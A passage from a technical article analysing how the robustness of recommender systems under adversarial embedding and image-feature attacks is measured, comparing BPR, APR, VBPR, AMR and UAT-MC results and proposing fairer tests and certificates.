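We cannot attribute the effect in this experiment to density alone, because removing inactive users and rare items also makes the dataset smaller and changes the ratio of users to items. Anelli and colleagues found that both were related to the size of the drop. The results of He and colleagues show a similar pattern across datasets, with BPR at ε = 0.5 losing most on Gowalla (density 0.04%), less on Yelp (0.11%) and least on Pinterest (0.27%). The pattern does not hold across the two papers, since BPR lost 40% on LastFM, which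 has a density of 1%, although the different list lengths make that comparison loose. A study of the gap should report the density of its data and include at least one sparse dataset, because MovieLens, at 4.5%, is unusually dense.

### Four measures of the gap

Researchers usually express robustness by comparing a model's performance before and after an attack, according to the review *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024). There are several ways to extend this comparison to two models, and they can lead to conflicting conclusions. Let N and N′ be the naturally trained model's scores before and after the attack, and A and A′ those of the adversarially trained model.

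- The difference in relative drops is (N − N′)/N − (A − A′)/A, in percentage points.
- The ratio of relative drops is the first of these two fractions divided by the second.
- The score-under-attack gap is A′ − N′.
- The split of that gap separates what existed before the attack from what the attack added:

A′ − N′ = (A − N) + [(N − N′) − (A − A′)]

The term A − N is the clean gap, the adversarially trained model's lead without an attack. The bracketed term is the difference in absolute drops. Anelli and colleagues' scores give the following values.

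| ε = 0.5, nDCG@10 | LastFM, single-step | LastFM, PGD | MovieLens, single-step | MovieLens, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drop, BPR | 40.2% | 95.1% | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Relative drop, APR | 11.3% | 57.5% | 9.3% | 50.0% |
| Difference in relative drops | 28.9 points | 37.6 points | 8.4 points | 11.5 points |
| Ratio of relative drops | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Score-under-attack gap | 0.0931 | 0.0930 | 0.0051 | 0.0059 |
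| Clean gap | 0.0388 | 0.0388 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Difference in absolute drops | 0.0543 | 0.0542 | 0.0036 | 0.0044 |

On LastFM, three measures correctly computed from the same six scores show different changes in APR's advantage when PGD replaces the single-step attack. The advantage falls by more than half when measured by the ratio, grows by almost a third when measured by the difference in relative drops, and does not change when measured by the score-under-attack gap.

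The ratio falls partly because no model can lose more than 100%. Once APR has lost 57.5%, the ratio cannot exceed 1.74. A weak attack that barely affects APR can make the ratio very large, because APR's loss is the denominator. If APR loses 0.1% and BPR loses 1%, the ratio is 10, though both losses are negligible.

Another weakness of the difference in relative drops is that it ignores how good the rankings were before the attack. The popularity list has no embeddings, so an embedding attack cannot lower its score. On Gowalla at ε = 0.5, this measure gives the list an advantage of 26.3 points over BPR, more than APR's 23.4. Yet the list's NDCG is 0.043, while the attacked BPR model still scores about 0.138.

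The score-under-attack gap avoids this error because it compares the quality of the recommendations users would receive. But it also includes any advantage a model had before the attack. On LastFM, the clean gap makes up 42% of the score-under-attack gap, so only 58% reflects smaller losses under attack. It is therefore worth reporting the two parts separately every time.

Small gaps should be interpreted with particular care. On MovieLens, the clean gap of 0.0015 equals the effect of moving nine of the 6,040 withheld films from outside the top 10 to first place, and the gap of 0.0059 under PGD equals the effect of moving about 36. Neither figure has an error bar.

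The constant gap of 0.093 on LastFM is not a general finding either, because the PGD scores behind it are averages over iterations. At iteration 50, the scores are 0.0051 for BPR and 0.1106 for APR, which gives a gap of 0.106, a 43-point difference in relative drops and a ratio of 1.8. All three are higher than the values computed from the averaged scores.

### Why "15 times stronger" is not 15 times the damage

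Anelli and colleagues write that PGD, after 25 iterations, had a 15.1 times stronger impact on BPR than the single-step attack. The figure comes from dividing the scores that remained after the attacks, 0.1216 for the single step and 0.0080 for PGD. Measured by the drop from the model's original score of 0.2033, PGD did 2.4 times as much damage, lowering the score by 0.1953 compared with 0.0817 for the single step.

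Dividing one model's remaining score by the other's exaggerates changes in scores near zero. Between iterations 25 and 50, BPR's score fell from 0.0080 to 0.0051, a further loss of 1.4% of its original value. Over the same interval, the quotient rose from 15.1 to 23.8, while the ratio of the two models' losses barely changed.

For APR, the same calculation understates the effect. Anelli and colleagues report that PGD at iteration 50 has 1.94 times the impact of the single-step attack, which they get by dividing the scores after each attack (0.2147 by 0.1106). But the score fell by 0.0274 under the single-step attack and by 0.1315 under PGD, so PGD did 4.8 times as much damage.

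| LastFM, PGD at iteration 50 against single-step | BPR | APR |
|---|---|---|
| Quotient of remaining scores | 23.8 | 1.9 |
| Ratio of losses | 2.4 | 4.8 |

The two rows suggest opposite conclusions about which model suffers more from the change of attack. Switching to the stronger attack increased APR's loss of quality more than BPR's, because the single step had already taken 40% of BPR's score and only 11% of APR's. One would expect this from a model trained against single steps. Under the stronger attack, APR still scored more than 20 times as high as BPR.

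### A curve over ε

Results from He and colleagues, expressed in the same measures, show that any single attack budget gives an incomplete picture of the robustness gap. The score-under-attack gaps below come from applying their relative drops to the NDCG@100 scores without attack, which they reported separately.

| | ε | Difference in relative drops | Ratio | Score-under-attack gap | Clean gap |
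|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.5 | 17.4 points | 4.7 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Yelp | 1 | 30.2 points | 3.4 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 32.8 points | 2.1 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Pinterest | 0.5 | 6.9 points | 3.7 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Pinterest | 1 | 17.9 points | 3.5 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| Pinterest | 2 | 32.3 points | 2.4 | 0.033 | 0.005 |
| Gowalla | 0.5 | 23.4 points | 9.1 | 0.076 | 0.033 |
| Gowalla | 1 | 39.8 points | 4.0 | 0.104 | 0.033 |
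| Gowalla | 2 | 48.8 points | 2.7 | 0.115 | 0.033 |

On every dataset, the ratio falls as ε grows, while the difference in relative drops rises. On Gowalla, the ratio alone would suggest a ninefold advantage at ε = 0.5 but less than a threefold one at ε = 2. The difference and the score-under-attack gap can't keep rising indefinitely. Once the attack is strong enough to reduce both models' scores almost to zero, these two measures approach zero and the ratio approaches 1. On Yelp, the gap has already levelled off at ε = 2.

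The gap can also be measured by how much more perturbation it takes to cause the same relative loss in APR as in BPR. On Gowalla, APR lost 29.2% at ε = 2, and interpolating between the tested budgets suggests that BPR would lose that much at about ε = 0.55, so the attacker needs about 3.6 times the budget against APR. The factor is 2.8 on Yelp and 2.1 on Pinterest. These factors are easier to interpret than a ratio of drops, but they depend on the scale of the embeddings, which APR increases.

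Anelli and colleagues drew such curves for LastFM, varying ε from 0.001 to 10 and using 25 iterations throughout. For both BPR and APR, the multi-step attacks at ε ≈ 0.1 did as much damage as a single step at ε = 0.5. They plotted the single-step result only at 0.5, so their curves do not show whether this factor of five holds at other budgets.

A useful test would run random noise, the single-step attack and PGD on both models at perhaps eight values of ε, from well below the training budget to the point where both models have lost nearly all their quality. The curve should also include ε = 0, where the score-under-attack gap is the clean gap. The plot should show the actual scores, with the random recommender and the popularity list as horizontal lines, and a table should give all four measures at each ε. PGD should run at each ε until the score settles, which may take a different number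 of iterations for each model.

The training budget can vary too. *Band Together* (2026) studies attacks that promote particular items in recommenders that use item images and text. It plots results over a grid, with the attack budget on one axis and the adversarial training budget on the other. It measures the relative increase in the share of users who see the target item in their top 50. Like the ratio of drops, this measure is unstable when its denominator is small. If the share rises from 0.1% to 1%, the gain is 900%, though 99% of users still don't see the item. But a grid of this kind would show whether an APR model trained at ε = 0.5 owes its resistance at ε = 2 to that setting, or whether other training budgets do better.

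No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to attack the embeddings of BPR and APR models directly, so the figures from 2018 and 2020 remain the main measurements. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Embedding Learning in Federated Recommendation* (2026) trains against the worst perturbation within a given distance, but does so to improve recommendations on unseen data. Its budget limits the length of the perturbation over all parameters together, so it is not comparable with an ε that applies to each embedding. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) develops attacks with fake users, and the evaluation library that Cheng and colleagues released with their review also tests fake accounts rather than perturbed embeddings.

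## Checking that the advantage is not an artefact of the attack

APR scored higher than BPR under every embedding attack described so far, but part of that lead could come from how robustness was tested. Embeddings can grow during training while the perturbation keeps a fixed length, which makes the perturbation smaller relative to the embeddings. Two attacks with the same ε may also move the embeddings by different distances. Finally, an attack that happens to work badly on one model will make that model look robust.

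### Embeddings that grow during training

He et al. tracked the combined norm (length) of the user and item embedding matrices during training on Yelp and Gowalla. APR increased it, and L2 regularisation reduced it. They call the increase reasonable because a perturbation of fixed length has less effect on longer embeddings.

To see how much this can matter, multiply every embedding in a trained model by c. All scores grow by a factor of c², so every user's list stays the same. Under attack, the score becomes

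(cp + Δᵤ) · (cq + Δᵢ) = c² (p + Δᵤ/c) · (q + Δᵢ/c)

An attack of size ε on the enlarged model can therefore do only as much damage as an attack of size ε/c on the original. Doubling a BPR model's stored numbers would make it look twice as robust without any training or any change to its recommendations.

For one user and two items, the effect can be calculated with a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget can reverse their order. Let p be the user's embedding and d = qᵢ − qⱼ the difference between the items. Under attack, the lead of i over j is

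(p + Δᵤ) · (d + Δᵢ − Δⱼ) = p·d + Δᵤ·d + p·(Δᵢ − Δⱼ) + Δᵤ·(Δᵢ − Δⱼ)

Each perturbation has a length of at most ε, so Δᵢ − Δⱼ has a length of at most 2ε. A dot product is never lower than minus the product of the two lengths. The last three terms can therefore reduce the lead by at most ε‖d‖, 2ε‖p‖ and 2ε², and the order is safe if

p·d > ε‖d‖ + 2ε‖p‖ + 2ε²

The table applies this to the triple worked through in the training section, with ε = 0.25. The last row gives the lowest lead found in a search over all permitted perturbations.

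| | Original | All vectors doubled | User doubled, items halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead without attack | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Lead that guarantees safety | 0.875 | 1.625 | 1.25 |
| Lowest lead under attack | −0.12 | 0.96 | −0.52 |

All three versions rank the items identically without an attack. The attack can reverse the original order, but provably cannot once every vector is doubled. Doubling the user vector and halving the item vectors leaves every score unchanged but makes the order much easier to reverse. The result of a test with a fixed ε therefore depends partly on how the model's vectors are scaled.

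He et al. anticipated the objection about scale, replying that scaling up the parameters is a trivial solution that would not make a model rank unseen data better, whereas APR did. On Gowalla it raised the hit ratio by 13.5% and NDCG by 16.8%. These gains show that APR did more than enlarge the embeddings, but not that the other changes made the model resistant to attack. APR could have improved the rankings by changing the directions of the embedding vectors and gained its resistance by lengthening them.

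Scale alone could account for the whole difference if APR's embeddings were longer than BPR's by the same factors as the extra budget needed against APR (3.6 on Gowalla, 2.8 on Yelp and 2.1 on Pinterest). The vertical axis of the norm plot for Yelp runs from 600 to 1,800 and also has to fit the lower curve for L2 regularisation, so APR's norm was less than three times BPR's. The axis for Gowalla runs from 500 to 2,500, which leaves room for a larger factor. These limits assume that the plotted values are lengths, not squared lengths. If they were squared, the average embedding on Yelp would be between 0.1 and 0.2 long, and a perturbation of 0.5 would have wrecked the rankings. The plots cover only 200 epochs on Yelp and 100 on Gowalla, while the main experiment ran for 1,000, so the norms may have grown further. Scale could therefore explain anything from a small part of APR's resistance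 to all of it.

### A budget relative to the embeddings

The remedy is to limit each perturbation to a fraction ρ of the vector it changes, so that ‖Δᵥ‖ ≤ ρ‖v‖ for every embedding v. The same derivation then gives the condition

p·d > ρ‖p‖‖d‖ + (ρ + ρ²)‖p‖(‖qᵢ‖ + ‖qⱼ‖)

Both sides now grow by c² when all vectors grow by c. At ρ = 0.25, the original triple would need a lead of 0.84 to be certified and has 0.6, while the doubled triple would need 3.37 and has 2.4. Neither is certified, and we would expect the results to match because the two models make the same recommendations. Doubling the user vector and halving the item vectors also gives the same result as the original.

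A relative budget also has a drawback, because it hardly perturbs short embeddings. Items with few interactions often have short embeddings, since training has rarely updated them. A tester can instead use one ε for the whole model, equal to a fixed fraction of that model's average embedding length. Reporting both versions would show whether the choice changes the result.

Another check takes less work and requires no new attack. The tester multiplies the BPR embeddings by a constant so that their average length equals APR's, then repeats the original test. If the enlarged BPR model loses as little as APR does, scale explains the advantage. If APR still loses less, the remaining difference must come from the way APR arranges the vectors. Testers could have done this with the 2018 models, since it takes one multiplication and one more run of the attack.

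All of these corrections miss one kind of rescaling. Stretching a single axis of the user embeddings and shrinking the same axis of the item embeddings by the same factor leaves every score unchanged but changes the lengths and angles of the vectors. To prevent this, the tester can first rewrite both models in a standard form in which users and items have equal weight on every axis. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent axes, can produce this form, and with 64 axes it takes little computing time.

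### Equal ε, unequal perturbations

The comparison between single-step and multi-step attacks has a related problem. In Anelli and colleagues' experiments, ε limits the length of the whole perturbation vector in the single-step attack but only the size of each entry in the multi-step attack. With steps of length ε/4 and 64 entries per embedding, the multi-step attack can move an embedding by up to 8ε, the length of a perturbation with every entry at the limit.

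| Attack | Greatest distance an embedding can move |
|---|---|
| Single step | ε |
| Multi-step, 4 steps | ε |
| Multi-step, 25 steps | 6.25ε |
| Multi-step, 50 steps | 8ε |

These are upper limits for an attack that starts from the unperturbed embeddings, as BIM does. The total distance is shorter if the steps change direction. PGD's random start could increase it. If the random start drew each entry uniformly between −ε and ε, the perturbation would typically have a length of 4.6ε before the first step.

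The published equations do not specify whether a step has length ε/4 for each embedding or for the whole model. Only the per-embedding reading fits the results. If the limit applied to the whole model, 25 steps would move LastFM's 36,011 embeddings by a combined distance of at most 3.1, compared with 95 for the single step. An attack that small could hardly have done more than twice the damage of the single step, as the reported attack did.

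The version of the study that Anelli and colleagues published in 2021 doesn't resolve the problem, since it describes the same clipping and step size. The documentation of Elliot, a software library for building and testing recommenders, gives a different default step size for the same attack, 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, so the steps together cover at most 2.5ε. That is closer to the single-step attack, but the two are equal in size only if the software also limits the length of the whole perturbation.

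Elliot also illustrates the opposite error. Its example configuration sets ε to 0.1 but takes 20 steps of size 0.00001. If the step size is a length, the attack can move an embedding by at most 0.0002, or 1/500 of the budget. With these settings, almost any model would appear nearly immune to the multi-step attack.

To make the budgets equal, the attack must check the length of the whole perturbation after each step. If the length exceeds ε, the attack multiplies the perturbation by ε/‖Δ‖, which shortens it without changing its direction. Libraries for image attacks already distinguish the two kinds of limit. The clipping function in IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils* requires the user to name the norm. It clips entry by entry only for the maximum norm, and uses the length of the whole perturbation for the Euclidean norm. A study should also report the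 average and largest length of the perturbations it applied, because a mistake of either kind would then be obvious.

### What remains of the multi-step results

The comparison between BPR and APR under the multi-step attack is still valid, subject to the question of scale, because the attack and its limits were the same for both models. The finding that BIM and PGD do about equal damage also holds, at least if their starting points did not differ much in length.

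These experiments do not show that multi-step attacks are stronger for a given budget. Anelli and colleagues concluded that multi-step attacks need only a fifth of the budget, because 25 steps at ε ≈ 0.1 matched a single step at ε = 0.5. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (Merra, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of the team, repeats the comparison. But 25 steps of 0.025 can move an embedding by 0.625, further than the single step's 0.5. The two attacks may have done similar damage because they moved the embeddings by similar distances.

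Multi-step attacks are probably somewhat stronger than single-step attacks when the perturbations are equally long. In the worked triple, recomputing the directions did more damage without lengthening any perturbation. How much this adds on a whole model has not been measured. A fair comparison could start with the damage after four steps of BIM, the last step at which the perturbation cannot be longer than the single-step attack's.

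It is also unclear whether APR is particularly weak against types of attack not used in its training. On LastFM, its performance fell about five times as much under PGD as under the single-step attack. This would be expected if APR defended only against the attack used in training, but a larger perturbation could also produce the same pattern. When He and colleagues raised the single-step budget on Gowalla from 0.5 to 2, the drop in APR's performance grew tenfold, although the type of attack stayed the same.

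### When the gradient misleads the attacker

Equal budgets do not guarantee that an attack searches equally well on both models. Both attacks follow the gradient, which can be uninformative even when a damaging perturbation exists close by. Researchers in image classification call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in the title of a 2018 paper that obfuscated gradients "give a false sense of security". Anelli and colleagues cite that paper only for its comparison of BIM and PGD.

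Matrix factorisation is less prone to this kind of artefact than a deep network, because its scores are plain dot products. The risk comes from the factor 1 − σ(m) in the gradient of the loss, where m is the chosen item's lead in score over the other item. A triple whose chosen item trails by 1 has about 110 times as much influence on the direction of the attack as one whose chosen item leads by 5. The attack therefore concentrates on pairs that the model already ranks in the wrong order, where widening the gap may not lower NDCG any further.

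Larger embeddings make vanishing gradients more likely. Doubling all vectors multiplies every lead by four, so a lead of 5 becomes 20. If the software computes 1 − σ(m) directly in 32-bit arithmetic, the result rounds to exactly zero when the lead m is above about 17. If all of a user's training triples have leads above that value, the user's embedding has no gradient and the attack doesn't change it. This failure would tend to favour APR, which lengthens embeddings and continues to widen leads that BPR would not change. The tester can detect it by counting the embeddings whose perturbation is shorter than ε. Dividing all leads by a constant before computing the loss restores the missing gradients. For each model, the tester should try several constants and keep the one that does the most damage.

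Recommenders can obscure the gradient in other ways. Some services round their embeddings to a few bits to save memory, so a small change either has no effect or makes a score jump. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and a gradient attack does nothing, while random noise of the same size may do some damage. If a system adds random variation to its lists, the gradient differs each time, so the attack's steps partly cancel out and the measured damage varies widely from run to run. Filtering items down to a few hundred candidates before the model ranks them has a similar effect to rounding, because a small change in score doesn't show that an item is about to drop out of the candidate set.

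An adaptive attack is designed for the ways in which the defended model differs from the undefended one. If the defence rounds the embeddings, the attacker can compute the gradient as if they were exact and round only when measuring the damage. If it adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws before each step. If it uses a filter, the attacker includes the filter's scores in the loss. The known differences for APR are longer embeddings and larger leads, so an adaptive attack would use a budget relative to embedding length and a loss that does not fade as leads grow.

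### Testing the attack itself

The simplest test is to run more steps, but the attack may not have finished even when the score has settled. On LastFM, Anelli and colleagues found that BIM increased the number of different items that BPR recommended from 6,220 to 10,928 after 25 iterations, but the number later fell steadily to a minimum of 1,948. BPR's accuracy was already close to zero at iteration 25, but the perturbation was still changing the lists substantially. The tester should also repeat the attack with smaller steps, because large ones can jump back and forth across the most damaging point.

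A second test starts the attack from several random points inside the budget. If the final scores differ a lot, the search is getting stuck, and more restarts will probably find something worse. In image classification, a tester can attack each picture separately and keep the worst result for each. Users of a recommender share the item embeddings, however, so the worst results for two users may require different changes to the same item. The tester must therefore average the scores over all users for each restart and keep the restart with the lowest average. Combining each user's worst restart would describe an attack that nobody could carry out, unless the study explicitly assumes a separate attack on every user.

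Another check is to compare the gradient attack on embeddings with attacks that use less information. Cheng and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, and black-box if the attacker knows neither. The gradient attack is white-box, so it should do at least as much damage as any attack that ignores the model's gradients, and it has failed if it does less.

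One such attack computes the perturbation on the BPR model and adds it to the APR embeddings. Transferred perturbations usually do less damage than those computed on the attacked model itself. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* explains that, in neural networks, adversarial examples tend to overfit the model that produced them. A transferred perturbation that hurts APR more than APR's own attack does would therefore be strong evidence of masking. The test makes sense only if the axes of the two models roughly correspond. Models that branched from the same BPR checkpoint probably meet this condition, at least early on. Models trained from different random starting points do not, so the tester would first have to rotate one set of embeddings to match the other. If the budget is relative to vector length, the tester should also rescale the perturbation,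 because APR's longer vectors allow a larger shift.

Another check uses random search instead of gradients. The tester proposes random changes to the embeddings, measures NDCG and keeps a change only if the score falls. Searching all 6.8 million embedding values on Gowalla this way would be impractical, but a single user has only 64 if the item embeddings are held fixed. Comparing this search with a gradient attack on the embeddings of the same few hundred users would show whether the gradient points in a useful direction, though it would not test the attack on item embeddings.

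The last test changes the attacker's objective. The attack of He and colleagues uses randomly drawn unchosen items. Most of these are far down the list, and lifting them a little does not affect the top 100. A more damaging attack would concentrate on the items just below the withheld one. It could also use the withheld items directly, since the tester knows them and wants the worst case for exactly this score. NDCG has no useful gradient because ranks change in jumps, but the tester can replace the rank of item i with a smooth estimate:

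rank(i) ≈ 1 + Σⱼ σ((ŷᵤⱼ − ŷᵤᵢ)/τ)

Each item well ahead of i adds almost 1 to the sum, and each item well behind adds almost nothing. The constant τ sets how gradual the change between them is. It has to be proportional to the spread of each model's scores, or the model with larger embeddings will again have weaker gradients. The attacker can then put the estimated rank into the NDCG formula and minimise the result directly. This attack would probably lower both models' NDCG below the published values, but it is impossible to predict which would fall further.

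A model's score must approach zero as ε grows, because an attacker with an unlimited budget can place any item at any rank. This provides a sanity check that needs no new attack, since a curve that levels off well above zero indicates a faulty one. In the published results, APR's score keeps falling as ε grows, and the multi-step attack does more damage than the single-step one. Both results are expected without masking, although the unequal budgets weaken the second. Nobody appears to have run the transfer, gradient-free or ranking-loss tests on this pair of models.

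### What an attack can prove

Even an attack that passes every test gives only an upper limit on a model's worst-case score, because another perturbation might lower the score further. The worked triple is small enough to compare the limits with the true worst-case score.

| Worked triple | ε |
|---|---|
| The certificate guarantees the order up to | 0.179 |
| The order can actually be reversed from | 0.210 |
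| The single-step attack first reverses it at | 0.219 |

The single-step attack fails to show that the order is unsafe at ε = 0.215, and the certificate fails to show that it is safe at 0.2. Some attacks on image classifiers search for the smallest perturbation that changes the result, instead of the greatest damage at a fixed ε. One example is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which the attack library Torchattacks implements with adjustable numbers of steps and restarts. A recommender version would look for the smallest ε that pushes a user's withheld item out of the top k. The value it found for each user would still be only an upper limit on the budget that the user's list can withstand.

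An attack gives an upper limit on each model's worst-case score, but the difference between those limits is not a limit on the true gap. Suppose the adversarially trained model scores 0.15 under attack and the naturally trained one scores 0.10, an apparent gap of 0.05. If their true worst cases are 0.08 and 0.09, the naturally trained model is slightly more robust. If they are 0.14 and 0.02, the true gap is 0.12. The measured gap can be too large or too small, depending on which model's worst case the attack missed by more.

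On LastFM, 50 iterations of PGD reduced BPR's score to 0.0051 and APR's to 0.1106. A stronger attack could lower either score further, possibly to 0, so APR's true worst-case advantage over BPR lies between −0.0051 and 0.1106. BPR's score can fall by at most another 0.0051, so a researcher should spend nearly all further effort on attacking APR.

To guarantee a gap, we need a lower bound on the adversarially trained model's robustness and an upper bound on the naturally trained model's. The certificate can provide the lower bound, and the attack on the naturally trained model provides the upper bound.

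1. For each user, take the withheld item i and check the inequality for the pair formed with every other item j in the ranking.
2. Count the items for which it fails. These are the items that already rank above i or might overtake it.
3. Add 1 to get the worst rank that item i could reach, and compute the user's NDCG at that rank.
4. Average over all users.

If the withheld item is at rank 3 and 40 other items fail the check, its rank cannot fall below 41. That user's NDCG@100 is then at least 0.185, compared with 0.5 without an attack. No perturbation within the budget can push the average NDCG@100 below the certified score. If C is the certified score of the adversarially trained model and N′ is the naturally trained model's score under attack, the true gap is at least C − N′. If C − N′ is positive, the advantage is proven for that budget and those data.

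This certificate is conservative because it lets the attacker perturb the user and item i differently for each competing item, while a real attacker has to choose one perturbation of each for all of them. It also adds up three worst cases that cannot all occur at once. For a single pair, the exact minimum is easy to find because the worst perturbation lies in the plane of p and d, which leaves only one angle to search. Using the exact minimum raises the guaranteed lead in the doubled triple from 0.775 to 0.957.

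At the budgets in the published tests, even the improved version would probably prove very little. The plotted norms suggest that embeddings on Yelp have lengths of very roughly 2 to 6. With a length of 4 and ε = 0.5, the inequality requires a lead of about 7 over an unrelated item, while the highest possible score for two such vectors is 16. To count in NDCG@100, a withheld item would need that lead over all but 99 of some 25,800 businesses. At ε = 0.05, a lead of 0.7 would be enough, and the certificate might guarantee a useful share of the NDCG score. A proof for embedding perturbations would also not cover fake accounts, which need a different kind of certificate.

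## Testing against altered item images and text

Recommenders that use item images or text allow a more realistic test of the robustness gap, because any seller can upload an altered photograph or a reworded title, while only an insider can change a stored embedding. In *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021) raised an item's rank by slightly changing its photograph, without knowing the model's parameters. They approximated the gradient, and the attack worked on two datasets even when images only modestly improved the recommendations.

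### From a photograph to a score

The usual baseline is VBPR (Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking), which adds image features to matrix factorisation. An image classifier, trained beforehand, turns each photograph into a long vector cᵢ. The recommender then learns a matrix E that maps this vector into the space of the user embeddings. Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, use a slightly simplified form:

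ŷᵤᵢ = pᵤ · (qᵢ + E cᵢ)

Here qᵢ contains what the model has learned from clicks and purchases, and E cᵢ contains the information it extracts from the photograph. A new item has no purchases, so its qᵢ is zero and the photograph alone determines its score. About half of the test items in Tang and colleagues' two datasets were new in this sense.

A tester can perturb either the photograph or its feature vector cᵢ. A pixel attack needs gradients through the whole image classifier, while a feature attack only adds a vector Δᵢ to cᵢ. Tang and colleagues perturb the features during training, because training the image network on sparse purchase data could easily cause overfitting and would take far longer. However, a perturbed feature vector may not match any possible photograph, and a barely visible change in the pixels may move the features much further than ε. Likewise, a perturbed text vector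 may not correspond to any sentence.

The feature attack is easier to analyse than the embedding attack. Shifting the features of items i and j changes the lead of i over j by (Eᵀpᵤ) · (Δᵢ − Δⱼ), so the attacker can reduce the lead by up to 2ε‖Eᵀpᵤ‖. If ‖Eᵀpᵤ‖ is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the attacker needs an ε above 0.15 to reverse the order. Multiplying pᵤ, qᵢ and E by a constant scales the lead and the attacker's effect by the same factor, so lengthening the embeddings this way doesn't make a model look more robust. But a model can resist the attack just by giving images little weight, so the comparison should include a naturally trained model that ignores the content altogether.

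### AMR against VBPR

Tang and colleagues' method, AMR (Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation), applies APR's procedure to the image features instead of the embeddings. They trained a VBPR model for about 2,000 epochs, then continued training one copy with VBPR and another with AMR. They tested on a sample of Pinterest data and on women's products from Amazon, ranking each withheld item against 999 others.

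The paper reports the relative drops under a single-step feature attack. The table applies these drops to the scores without attack. It also includes the paper's BPR model, which a feature attack cannot affect because it uses no images.

| NDCG@10 | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest, VBPR | 0.116 | 0.111 | 0.102 | 0.079 |
| Pinterest, AMR | 0.123 | 0.120 | 0.115 | 0.100 |
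| Pinterest, BPR without images | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Amazon, VBPR | 0.111 | 0.102 | 0.077 | 0.036 |
| Amazon, AMR | 0.117 | 0.115 | 0.111 | 0.093 |
| Amazon, BPR without images | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 |

At ε = 0.2, VBPR lost 31.8% of its NDCG on Pinterest and 67.7% on Amazon, while AMR lost 18.4% and 20.2%. AMR's lead over VBPR under attack was 0.021 on Pinterest and 0.057 on Amazon, compared with 0.007 and 0.006 without an attack. Nearly all of its lead under attack on Amazon therefore came from its smaller losses. At ε = 0.1, VBPR already scored lower on Amazon than a non-personalised list of the most popular products, which scored 0.083.

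AMR may protect better on Amazon partly because of the perturbation size (ε) used in training. It ranked items best when trained with ε = 0.1 on Pinterest and ε = 1 on Amazon. If Tang and colleagues attacked the models trained with those settings, their strongest attack used twice the training ε on Pinterest but a fifth of it on Amazon.

At ε = 0.2, the model without images outscored AMR on both datasets, even though it has no useful way to rank new items, which made up about half of the test. Against an attack of that size, ignoring the photographs would have protected overall ranking quality better than adversarial training did, but new items would have had almost no chance of being recommended.

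The test used the same kind of single-step attack as the training and perturbed features instead of photographs. AMR leaves the image classifier unchanged, so a small change in the pixels can still cause a large change in the features. *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which AMR protected only partially against attacks on the product photographs.

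### Adversarially training the image classifier

The obvious remedy is to adversarially train the image classifier instead of the recommender. Anelli and colleagues tested this with a scenario in which a seller who wants to promote sandals perturbs their photographs so that the classifier misclassifies the sandals as a more popular category, such as running shoes. The recommender then receives features resembling those of running shoes and ranks the sandals higher.

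The study tested 54 combinations of attack, defence and recommender on clothing data from Amazon and on Tradesy, a second-hand marketplace. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and Carlini & Wagner, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The attacker knew the classifier's parameters. To measure promotion, Anelli and colleagues counted how many items from the attacked category appeared in users' top-k lists, and also gave more weight to items near the top.

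They concluded that a hardened classifier did not always protect the recommender, particularly against the Carlini & Wagner attack. This is likely because the defence trains the classifier to give the right label, whereas the recommender uses features from a layer below the label. A perturbed image of a sandal can still be classified as a sandal while its features shift in a direction that raises its score against many users' embeddings. Training the classifier does not penalise this shift because it does not take users into account. Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2021) returned to the subject in *A Study of Defensive Methods to Protect Visual Recommendation Against Adversarial Manipulation*.

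Image defences can also act before the recommender receives the features. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023) proposes a framework that reconstructs images and detects altered ones.

### UAT-MC: promotion through image and text together

In their robustness tests, Tang and colleagues measured the damage to overall ranking quality, but a seller usually wants to promote one product. *Band Together* introduces UAT-MC (Untargeted Adversarial Training with Multimodal Coordination) for this threat. The attacker perturbs the image and text features of a target item i to maximise

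(1/N) Σᵤ σ(ŷᵤᵢ − ŷᵤ,K)

where N is the number of users and ŷᵤ,K is the score of the item in the last place of user u's top K. Raising the average moves the item towards or past this threshold for as many users as possible. The attacker can choose only one perturbation of each kind for the item, so it has to be a compromise between users.

The defender does not know which item a seller will promote, so UAT-MC treats every item as a possible target. It otherwise follows APR's procedure, perturbing the image and text features of both items in each triple. The only addition is a term in the attacker's objective for the cosine similarity between the image and text gradients, weighted by α.

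This addition coordinates the image and text perturbations. Without it, they may push an item towards different audiences, because different users tend to dominate the two gradients. The study measured the overlap between two groups, the users with the most influence on the image gradient and those with the most influence on the text gradient. On average, only 26% to 58% of the users in either group belonged to both, depending on the dataset and model.

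The tests used three categories of Amazon products and two recommenders, the graph neural network MMGCN and a version of VBPR with text added. For each combination, the study attacked 100 unpopular items one at a time, limiting the changes to 10% of the length of the feature vectors. The table shows the average share of users with the attacked item in their top 50, before and after a coordinated ten-step PGD attack. UAT is the same training without coordination.

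| Before → after attack | Naturally trained | UAT | UAT-MC | NDCG@10 cost of UAT-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby, VBPR | 0.667% → 4.143% | 0.622% → 2.451% | 0.621% → 1.544% | 6% |
| Baby, MMGCN | 0.622% → 3.421% | 0.472% → 0.516% | 0.479% → 0.520% | 16% |
| Sports, VBPR | 0.025% → 7.279% | 0.025% → 0.029% | 0.024% → 0.026% | 12% |
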